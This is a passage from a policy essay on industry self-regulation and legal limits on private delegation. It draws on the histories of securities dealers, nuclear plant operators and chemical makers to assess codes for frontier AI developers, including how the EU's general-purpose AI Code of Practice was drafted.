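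Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, concentrated on that guidance. He argued that the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax when Congress had set neither a rate nor a limit on the total. The majority relied on the statute's instruction to raise a "sufficient" amount. Gorsuch replied that "universal service", which the money was meant to fund, had no settled meaning, so the FCC could decide how much was sufficient.

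This objection is serious because a limit of "enough to pay for the programme" does little if the agency also decides how large the programme should be. The majority answered that the statute named the people who could benefit and restricted the subsidies to essential, affordable services that most households already bought. An AI law could have a worse version of this problem. If Congress told an agency to approve rules "sufficient" to prevent catastrophic harm, the agency would have no benchmark comparable to the services most households already buy.

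The majority and the dissent agreed that Congress must give clearer guidance when it grants broader powers. They also agreed on the separate rule against private delegation, but that agreement may not last. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that this rule exists, because she found nothing in the Constitution's text that appears to support it.

### Racehorses and stockbrokers

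In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the FTC's oversight. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change them, as Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan recounted in the same court's 2024 opinion. Congress had fixed the coal law in much the same way in 1937. By December 2025 the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had all accepted the rulemaking structure, according to TDN's *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*. Lower courts are now arguing mainly about enforcement.

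The Fifth Circuit still objected to the private body's enforcement powers. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of the 2025 ruling, but in June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion. The judges found too little federal oversight of the authority's use of executive power, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The Sixth Circuit had unanimously upheld the law six months earlier. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the authority did not have the final say over either rulemaking or enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported.

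Enforcement is harder partly because of when review happens. An agency can study a draft rule before it binds anyone, but a private body that searches a stable or suspends a trainer may cause harm before an official reviews the case.

The same problem arose with FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear its broader challenge to FINRA's structure, but the Court declined in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the government had opposed review partly because Alpine had already won relief on its private-delegation argument.

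The trial court then dismissed Alpine's whole complaint in 2026. Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA is a private entity, so the President does not have to appoint its officers (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). Other challenges continue. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation asked the appeals court in Washington to cancel penalties that FINRA had imposed and the SEC had upheld, arguing that FINRA enforces federal law through hearing officers whom no constitutional officeholder appointed (WLF's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026)).

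### Three ways to use an industry's AI rules

A voluntary AI code is the safest of the three designs. Hughes distinguished the 1933 codes from a law that merely gave trade associations "privileges or immunities". A code that offers its signatories an easier way to prove compliance looks much more like such a law, provided that other developers have another realistic way to do so. Producers could legally refuse the coal code of 1935, but the Court treated the tax that backed it as a penalty that left them no real choice. A government could not defend an AI code by calling it voluntary if refusing it would ruin a developer, especially if the developer's rivals controlled the code.

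A statute that binds each developer to its own safety framework also avoids the main problem in *Carter Coal*, because the developer writes rules for itself and no competitor can use them to limit its business. The legislature decides that every covered firm must have a framework and follow it, much as the law can hold a company to its published promises. Under this design, a firm may promise too little. That is a good reason for the legislature to set minimum requirements, but it does not give the firm a strong complaint about delegation. A developer might still object on other grounds, for example that a duty to publish its framework violates its freedom of speech.

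The American laws that use this second design are state laws, so the federal rule on Congress's lawmaking power does not apply to them. State constitutions have their own limits. In *Gibson Auto Co. v. Finnegan*, which Heller quoted, Wisconsin's supreme court objected that a code for car dealers left questions of public interest to a majority of the trade. The federal guarantee of due process also binds the states, so the reasoning in *Carter Coal* could still matter if a state let some developers regulate others.

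The third design, in which some developers write rules for all, carries the greatest risk. If the rules took effect without an official decision, the design would closely resemble the coal law of 1935. The Sixth Circuit said in 2023 that a private body may aid a public one, but that the arrangement is unlawful "if a private entity creates the law" (Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*).

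Congress could probably make the third design lawful by copying the coal law of 1937. It would have to specify which dangers the rules should address and how an agency should judge proposed rules. The agency would need the power to rewrite a proposal as well as reject it, because the first version of the horseracing law failed without that power. The agency should also control investigations and penalties, at least while the appeals courts disagree. A developer that had no part in the drafting could then argue its case before the agency and, if necessary, in court. For a narrow technical matter, such as a common format for reporting test results, courts would probably tolerate a larger role for industry, judging by the old railway standard.

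### The Meroni limits in the European Union

EU law has a similar doctrine, which began with *Meroni v High Authority* in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour.

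Under the judgment, an institution cannot delegate wider powers than it has, and the body that receives them must meet the same duties, such as giving reasons and accepting review by the courts. The institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise by objective criteria, not discretion wide enough to make policy. In 2014 the Court of Justice applied these limits less strictly when it let the EU's securities regulator restrict short selling, but that regulator is a public agency acting under detailed conditions.

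AI companies may sign a code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Such a code raises little difficulty under *Meroni*, because its drafters cannot bind companies that do not sign. The Act also allows the Commission to approve a code through a formal legal measure and give it "general validity" across the EU. That approval probably satisfies *Meroni* if the Commission examines the code's substance and takes responsibility for it. Member state representatives vote on such measures, and the EU courts can review them.

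But approval alone may not cure every defect. The High Authority could require the Brussels bodies to submit a decision for its approval, but the Court of Justice held that the power to refuse did not give it enough control. The AI Act gives the Commission more control, since a code gains general validity only when the Commission acts, whereas the Brussels bodies' decisions could take effect unless the High Authority's representative intervened. The Commission's legal position would be weaker if it adopted a code that it lacked the expertise to assess or felt unable to change. It also could not use its approval to create duties that the Act does not contain, because such a measure may only implement the law.

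## Later codes with an outside supervisor: securities dealers, nuclear plants and chemical makers

After 1935 several American industries kept writing their own rules, with different kinds of outside check. A federal commission must approve the rules securities dealers write. Nuclear plant operators set their own standards and inspect one another in private, while a federal regulator can shut any plant it considers unsafe. Chemical makers began with a code that nobody outside the industry approved or inspected. Their experience suggests that outside checks matter a great deal, but approving the text of the rules is not enough.

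### From the investment bankers' code to FINRA

FINRA, the stockbrokers' private regulator, grew out of a New Deal code. The Investment Bankers Association of America had tried since 1912 to raise standards, but it could not punish anyone, and many members preferred it that way. The 1933 Act gave the association's standards the force of law, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

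The code covered dealers who traded shares and bonds "over the counter", meaning outside the stock exchanges. About 2,200 dealers approved it and 44 objected, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, a history based on the organisation's early papers. The code committee introduced examinations to keep out unqualified salesmen. Its regional officials also tried to stop dealers offering discounts, so the code protected the dealers' margins as well as their customers.

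When the Supreme Court struck down the codes, the dealers wanted to keep theirs. Roosevelt's officials asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then a year old, to enforce it, but the SEC preferred an independent body under its supervision. The SEC drafted most of a bill, which Senator Francis Maloney of Connecticut introduced in January 1938. A dealers' committee, most of whose members came from large firms, then bargained over the wording. For example, the draft allowed punishment of dealers who had "violated" a rule, and the committee wanted this changed to "willfully violated". The dealers were in a strong bargaining position because the SEC, by one official's admission, had no detailed information about trade practices in their market, a problem the NRA had also faced five years earlier.

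The Maloney Act became law in June 1938. Small firms, fearing that "large Eastern houses" would dominate the new association, considered setting up regional ones. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, told the organisers to build from the bottom up, and the SEC insisted on fresh elections after the association registered. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year.

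The Act's framers had expected several associations, which would have given dealers some choice about who governed them. But for decades the NASD was the only one for over-the-counter dealers. Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 2007 the NASD took over member regulation from the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA, as Potter recounts in *FINRA*.

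### The power to approve and change rules

Two weeks after the NASD registered, Maloney (1939), in *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Security Markets*, told dealers in San Francisco that he hoped they would do most of the regulating themselves, leaving the SEC to police only a "submarginal fringe" that only criminal law could deter. He added that the government had kept enough control to protect individual dealers and prevent monopoly.

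On paper, that control is now much stronger than anything in the 1933 Act. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires FINRA and similar bodies to file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC must approve the change if it is consistent with the securities laws, and otherwise reject it. It has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to decide or to open formal proceedings, which can last until 240 days after publication. If it misses a deadline, the law treats the change as approved. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules can take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

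The SEC can also add, delete or rewrite rules on its own initiative, a power Congress had to give the Federal Trade Commission to save the horseracing law. Congress has also barred dealers' associations from adopting certain kinds of rules, such as those that fix minimum profits or discriminate unfairly among customers or dealers. Roosevelt had no such list of prohibitions when he approved the codes.

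But the SEC can review only the rules an association files, and the best-documented restriction on competition in the NASD's history was an unwritten convention.

### The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s the NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq, an electronic market where dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each share. Dealers earned money from the spread, the gap between those two prices. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, and the average stock had eleven dealers, so one of them should often have offered an eighth more or less than the others. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that prices ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛, hardly ever appeared for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, including Apple, so the spread on those stocks could not fall below 25 cents.

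An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 lost $250. With a spread of one eighth of a dollar, the loss would have been $125.

The SEC's 1996 report on the Nasdaq market described how dealers kept spreads wide. If the dealers in a stock were each quoting a spread of 75 cents or more, they all priced the stock only in quarters of a dollar. Senior traders taught this to junior ones as professional ethics. A dealer who broke the convention could expect calls of complaint, and some rivals refused to trade with him. Dealers normally gave a customer the best price on the screen, whoever had posted it, so one generous quote reduced everybody's earnings. As with open price filing in the 1930s, the screen let rivals see a price cut at once.

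The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, an anonymous trading system that was open only to dealers and large investors and hidden from the public. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, and about 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*, found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. The publicity may not be the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting on 24 May to narrow their spreads. Even so, dealers' costs cannot have halved in a week, so they probably do not explain the old spreads.

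Some economists rejected the charge of collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whatever price that dealer has posted. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. Spreads fell sharply on stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths, but not on the others. Barclay was a consultant to investors who were suing the dealers, but that does not make the comparison less informative. Preference trading may explain why a dealer had little to gain from a better quote, but it does not explain why rivals harassed dealers who offered one. Traders admitted to this harassment under oath.

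The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC replied, in effect, that investors paid the same price with or without such an agreement. Dealers may also have kept avoiding odd price steps after the scandal. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found signs that they still did so when rivals could see who was quoting.

### What the NASD did about it

The NASD knew about the convention by June 1990, when its Trading Committee discussed it and the complaining calls, and concluded that it was an "internal" matter for a dealers' trade association. In a 1992 memo, a senior executive recommended that the NASD protect dealers who narrowed their spreads. Top managers received the memo but opened no investigation. After the 1994 study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and looked for economic research to discredit the findings.

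Dealers dominated the NASD committees that both decided whether to bring disciplinary cases and judged them. Between 1991 and 1994 the NASD brought six formal cases against large firms for refusing to trade at their posted prices. In 1995, with the SEC investigating, it brought 13. It had been much keener to pursue firms that made heavy use of its automatic system for small orders, which the dealers disliked. In New York, committees made up largely of people from dealer firms delayed applications from new firms that seemed likely to use the system, and imposed restrictions that the NASD's rules did not authorise. Established firms thus created a barrier to entry without writing a rule that the SEC could have rejected.

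The SEC censured the NASD in 1996, and the NASD settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The NASD separated its regulatory work from the running of the market, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. The SEC also accepted some responsibility. It had supervised the NASD throughout, but did not open a formal inquiry until the autumn of 1994, after the study, several lawsuits and a series of newspaper stories. Two academics could expose the convention because they had access to the dealers' quotes.

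### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The chief executives of the nuclear utilities decided they could handle such problems better together. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the President's commission on the accident published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

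INPO is a private non-profit body to which every American nuclear utility belongs. Its standards describe how a well-run plant operates. According to Wallace's presentation on the system, companies help write the standards, but INPO has the final say. Its inspection teams combine permanent staff with people on loan from other plants, so they know what good practice looks like. The teams watch operators and maintenance crews at work and report to the utility's chief executive.

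INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them at private meetings of chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face colleagues who know its grade. If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board.

Poor grades can also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires access to INPO's reports as a condition of insurance. Wallace adds that a plant's grade affects its premium and coverage. Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, listed insurance rates alongside grades and industry pressure as ways of holding plants to account.

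Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success, gives the best-known explanation for their support. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so well-run utilities had a strong interest in how the worst-run ones operated. Federal law strengthened this interest by making every reactor owner contribute if an accident anywhere cost more than the plant's own liability insurance covered. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for the utilities' commitment to INPO.

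The other part of the explanation is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked a much harsher response from the government.

### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

The most revealing test of this system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two working reactors. INPO found clear signs of decline there in December 1984, and a year later it gave the plant its lowest grade, "marginal". INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and later raised his concerns in person.

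The NRC was also worried. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw a reactor operator leaning back in his chair with his eyes closed. The operator said he had been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. A year later the NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by the plant's staff. INPO raised the plant's grade to 4 after an inspection in October 1986.

Six engineers from General Electric, rather than either body, discovered how bad things were. The company had hired them to make its operators more professional. They found operators asleep on duty, complained to management without success and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors. Witnesses told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. Gutierrez (1987), in *Allegation of NRC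 Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, recorded a third-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake a government inspector.

The company blamed the operators. Pate disagreed, and in January 1988 he sent the company's directors a 12-page letter. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC. Pate wrote that managers had received "more than ample warning" and that nobody at headquarters seemed to have lost a job over the scandal. He wanted NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC to see the letter too. INPO used every source of pressure it had only after the government had closed the plant.

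The NRC had let Peach Bottom restart by June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. INPO had correctly diagnosed bad management more than two years before the shutdown. But its private criticism and poor grades did not persuade the company to change, and INPO could not shut down the reactors itself.

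### How much of the improvement was INPO's

American nuclear plants have become more reliable. They produced a little over half of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. No American power reactor has had another core meltdown. In 2025 the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top performance category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

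INPO's share of the credit is hard to establish. Every nuclear utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. Later, competition in electricity markets made unplanned shutdowns more expensive, and companies with good records bought plants from weaker owners. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. That seems reasonable, but these incentives worked alongside the NRC's, and utility chiefs would have had trouble saying which influenced them more.

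Both bodies have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the stuck valve, found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up for years while the plant was being inspected.

INPO's secrecy has attracted the most persistent criticism. Its defenders argue that staff speak more frankly, and inspectors write more bluntly, when reports stay private. But people living near a plant cannot find out whether it has the worst grade in the country. A public-interest group sued the NRC for its copies of INPO reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Outsiders also cannot check INPO's grades for fairness the way Christie and Schultz could check Nasdaq's prices. Pate's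 letter is public only because it ended up in government files.

Some critics think the government relies too much on the industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of abdicating its responsibility. Its examples include failures of emergency generators at a Georgia plant in 1990, an issue it says the NRC closed three years later without any new requirements. INPO is still a joint author of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the official account of American nuclear safety under an international treaty.

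In *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney objects that INPO has become bloated and ignores cost. Devanney says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. Utilities that can pass costs on to customers may not mind, but a small company hoping to build a new kind of reactor probably would.

### A chemical code without inspectors

An even worse disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation in December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, process safety and informing people who lived near their plants. They assessed their own progress, and the association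 did not publish the results for individual firms.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promises made any difference. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Federal law already required these plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business, so that large plants would not look dirty merely because they were large.

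Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members after it began. King and Lenox concluded that firms had joined for the sake of their reputations without following the codes, which was easy because the association had not expelled anyone for breaking them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reached a similar conclusion with data up to 2001. After accounting for firms' choice of whether to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

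From 2005, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) uses records from 1988 to 2010 and estimates that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about 69 per cent. Many of those years came before certification, so the outside audits cannot explain the whole effect. An auditor can also certify that a firm has a sound procedure for managing emissions without finding that its emissions have fallen.

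The difference between accidents and pollution fits Rees's explanation. An explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry's reputation, so firms share an interest in preventing one. Routine emissions attract much less attention, and a member that does nothing about them can still benefit from the programme's good reputation.

### Reputation, inspection and the threat of punishment

| | Securities dealers | Nuclear plants | Chemical makers before certification |
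|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Limited, because dealers gained from wide spreads until the public found out | Very strong, because one accident threatens every plant | Strong for major accidents, weak for routine pollution |
| Inspection | By the NASD, under the dealers' influence | By INPO and by the NRC | By the firms themselves |
| Power to expel | Real, and very damaging to a dealer | Less important than grades and insurance | Available but unused |
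| Public regulator | The SEC approves rules and can punish the association | The NRC can shut a plant | Enforced ordinary environmental and safety laws, but not the code |

Firms that share a reputation have a reason to care about safety at each other's companies, but only when the public is likely to notice a failure. Inspection matters because without it members can claim to comply when they don't. The power to expel members is useful if firms need to belong, but an association can misuse it to keep out competitors, as the NASD's treatment of applicants showed.

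The public regulator's power to act against individual firms seems to matter more than its power to approve rules. The SEC had extensive control over the NASD's rulebook but was slow to look at how dealers behaved. The NRC left INPO to write its own standards but could close Peach Bottom. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. In its chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission's final report concluded that the oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough.

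### Which conditions hold for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers share a reputation to some extent. If one company's model caused a disaster, legislators would probably impose new rules on all of them. But customers could also switch to a rival, which might gain more from their business than it lost from the rules. Nuclear utilities had little chance of gaining this way, because in 1979 most of them were regional monopolies whose customers could not switch to another utility.

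Direct competition also makes peer inspection harder. A utility could lend an engineer to another plant without revealing much commercially valuable information, but an AI developer would expose its research plans and training methods if it opened its laboratories to a competitor's staff. Independent inspectors could avoid this problem, but their pay would have to be high enough to attract people who could otherwise work for the developers. Developers would also need a safe way to tell one another about dangerous failures, because Three Mile Island showed what can happen when a warning at one plant does not reach another.

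The threat of expulsion is also weaker for AI developers. A dealer expelled by FINRA may have to close, whereas a developer that stays out of the EU AI Code can still lawfully sell its models. The fourth condition is easier to meet, and the EU has begun to meet it by giving its AI Office powers over developers whether or not they sign the code.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so their executives could easily meet and put pressure on a careless member, as nuclear executives do through INPO. A small group can also agree on things that harm the public. The Nasdaq dealers did so even with more than 500 firms, and they too described their convention as an ethic. If AI developers agreed not to release a model before testing it for a particular danger, an outsider would need to see the test results to know whether the delay protected the public or only the companies that were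 behind.

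## How the EU's code for general-purpose AI was written and what it requires

Trade associations drafted the New Deal codes, whereas 13 independent experts wrote the EU AI Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The companies it covers could only comment, but they had better access to the drafters than anyone else, and campaigners accused them of using it to weaken the text. Changes between the drafts partly support the accusation, though some of the rules the companies disliked stayed in.

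### The binding duties and the voluntary code

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on "providers", the companies that put AI models on the European market. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must document these models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

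These duties are binding but very general. For example, a provider must reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The original text of Article 56 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) required the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that would supply this detail. The EU AI Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a much longer chapter on safety and security for providers of the riskiest models.

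A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will then focus on whether the company follows the code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information.

However, signing a code does not prove compliance or give a company the "presumption of conformity" that it would get by following an official European standard. Under that presumption, the authorities must assume that a company complies until they have evidence that it doesn't.

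The Act originally also let the Commission give a code "general validity", but did not explain what this would mean for companies that had not signed. On one reading, the code would have become the only way for any provider to show compliance.

The Commission seems never to have used this power for the EU AI Code. It instead used a simpler procedure, in which the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments on 1 August 2025 that found the code adequate. EU legislators then abolished the power in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), arguing that codes with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission therefore cannot now extend the code to every developer,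 as Roosevelt could with a New Deal code. The question of whether general validity would satisfy the *Meroni* limits no longer arises.

If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, much as Roosevelt could impose a code on an industry that proposed none. This gave companies a reason to take part, because the Commission's rules might have been stricter.

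### Four rounds of drafting

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, before the Act entered into force. It received 427 responses to a first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. The Office set up four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on identifying, reducing and managing systemic risks.

The groups' chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code. Most were computer scientists or AI governance researchers. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence but did not pay them. They did not need a consensus and could keep a rule that most participants opposed, whereas the committees that write official European standards have to seek agreement.

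The first draft appeared on 14 November and ran to 36 pages. The second followed five weeks later and was almost twice as long. The third came out on 11 March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and the chairs met companies, member states and members of the European Parliament. The chairs missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the final text by more than two months.

The AI Office hosted the drafting, gave the chairs legal advice and worked with them throughout. The Office itself also wrote the template for summarising training data, although the Act had listed those summaries as a subject for a code to cover. Every provider has to complete the template, whether or not it signs the code.

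It is hard to say who was responsible for the final code. The chairs wrote the text, the companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether it was adequate. Nobody held a formal vote. The chairs also promised not to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Until then, the published drafts are the best evidence of who influenced what.

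### Unequal access to the chairs

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, but nobody seems to dispute that the workshops took place.

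The other participants, about 350 organisations, mostly followed the process through large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had received the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. At that point, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out.

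Authors' groups had similar complaints. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down names from her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The council called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

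The imbalance may have grown towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The article is an opinion piece, but Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he was well placed to know. They argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether the big technology companies signed it, which gave each company a reason to threaten not to sign.

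Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft while working for the AI Office. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

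The companies thought the process favoured their critics. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true if one counted organisations. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups' leaders as members of civil society and called their rules overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous".

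The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that the same channels had been open to everyone (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Article 56 gave the Commission a better defence. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". Only providers would have to carry out the commitments, and they knew most about how their models worked. The chairs could also meet anyone else who asked.

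Even with the same meetings and deadlines, participants would not have been on an equal footing. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. A large company could assign a team to each draft, while many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process.

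### What changed between the drafts

Some of the companies' requests are public, so comparing them with the drafts tests more directly whether the companies got what they wanted. Unequal access does not prove that they did. The table follows three provisions that they opposed.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that providers must assess | On a list for "potential consideration" | No longer a named compulsory risk, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
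| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate duty |
| Copyright infringement by the finished model | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Safeguards against infringing output, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms |

The third draft moved discrimination from a compulsory list of dangers to an optional one, and this is the best evidence of corporate influence. Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change in lobbying papers, in identical words. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described their work on that draft mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying, but this was clearly a change of substance.

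But there was also a legal argument for the move. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the argument was that much simpler software can discriminate too. The second draft already contained a note from the AI Office about this definition. However, the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

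The final text partly met their objection. Every signatory must list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and analyse which of them its model creates. Signatories still have considerable freedom to conclude that discrimination is not one of them. Some of the Act's leading negotiators in the Parliament said the final code was a compromise that kept the core protections.

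The companies fought hardest over copyright, and they won more there than on other subjects. The drafters weakened and then removed the duty to check datasets compiled by others. This matters to authors because a developer can get their books from someone else's dataset without copying them from the web itself.

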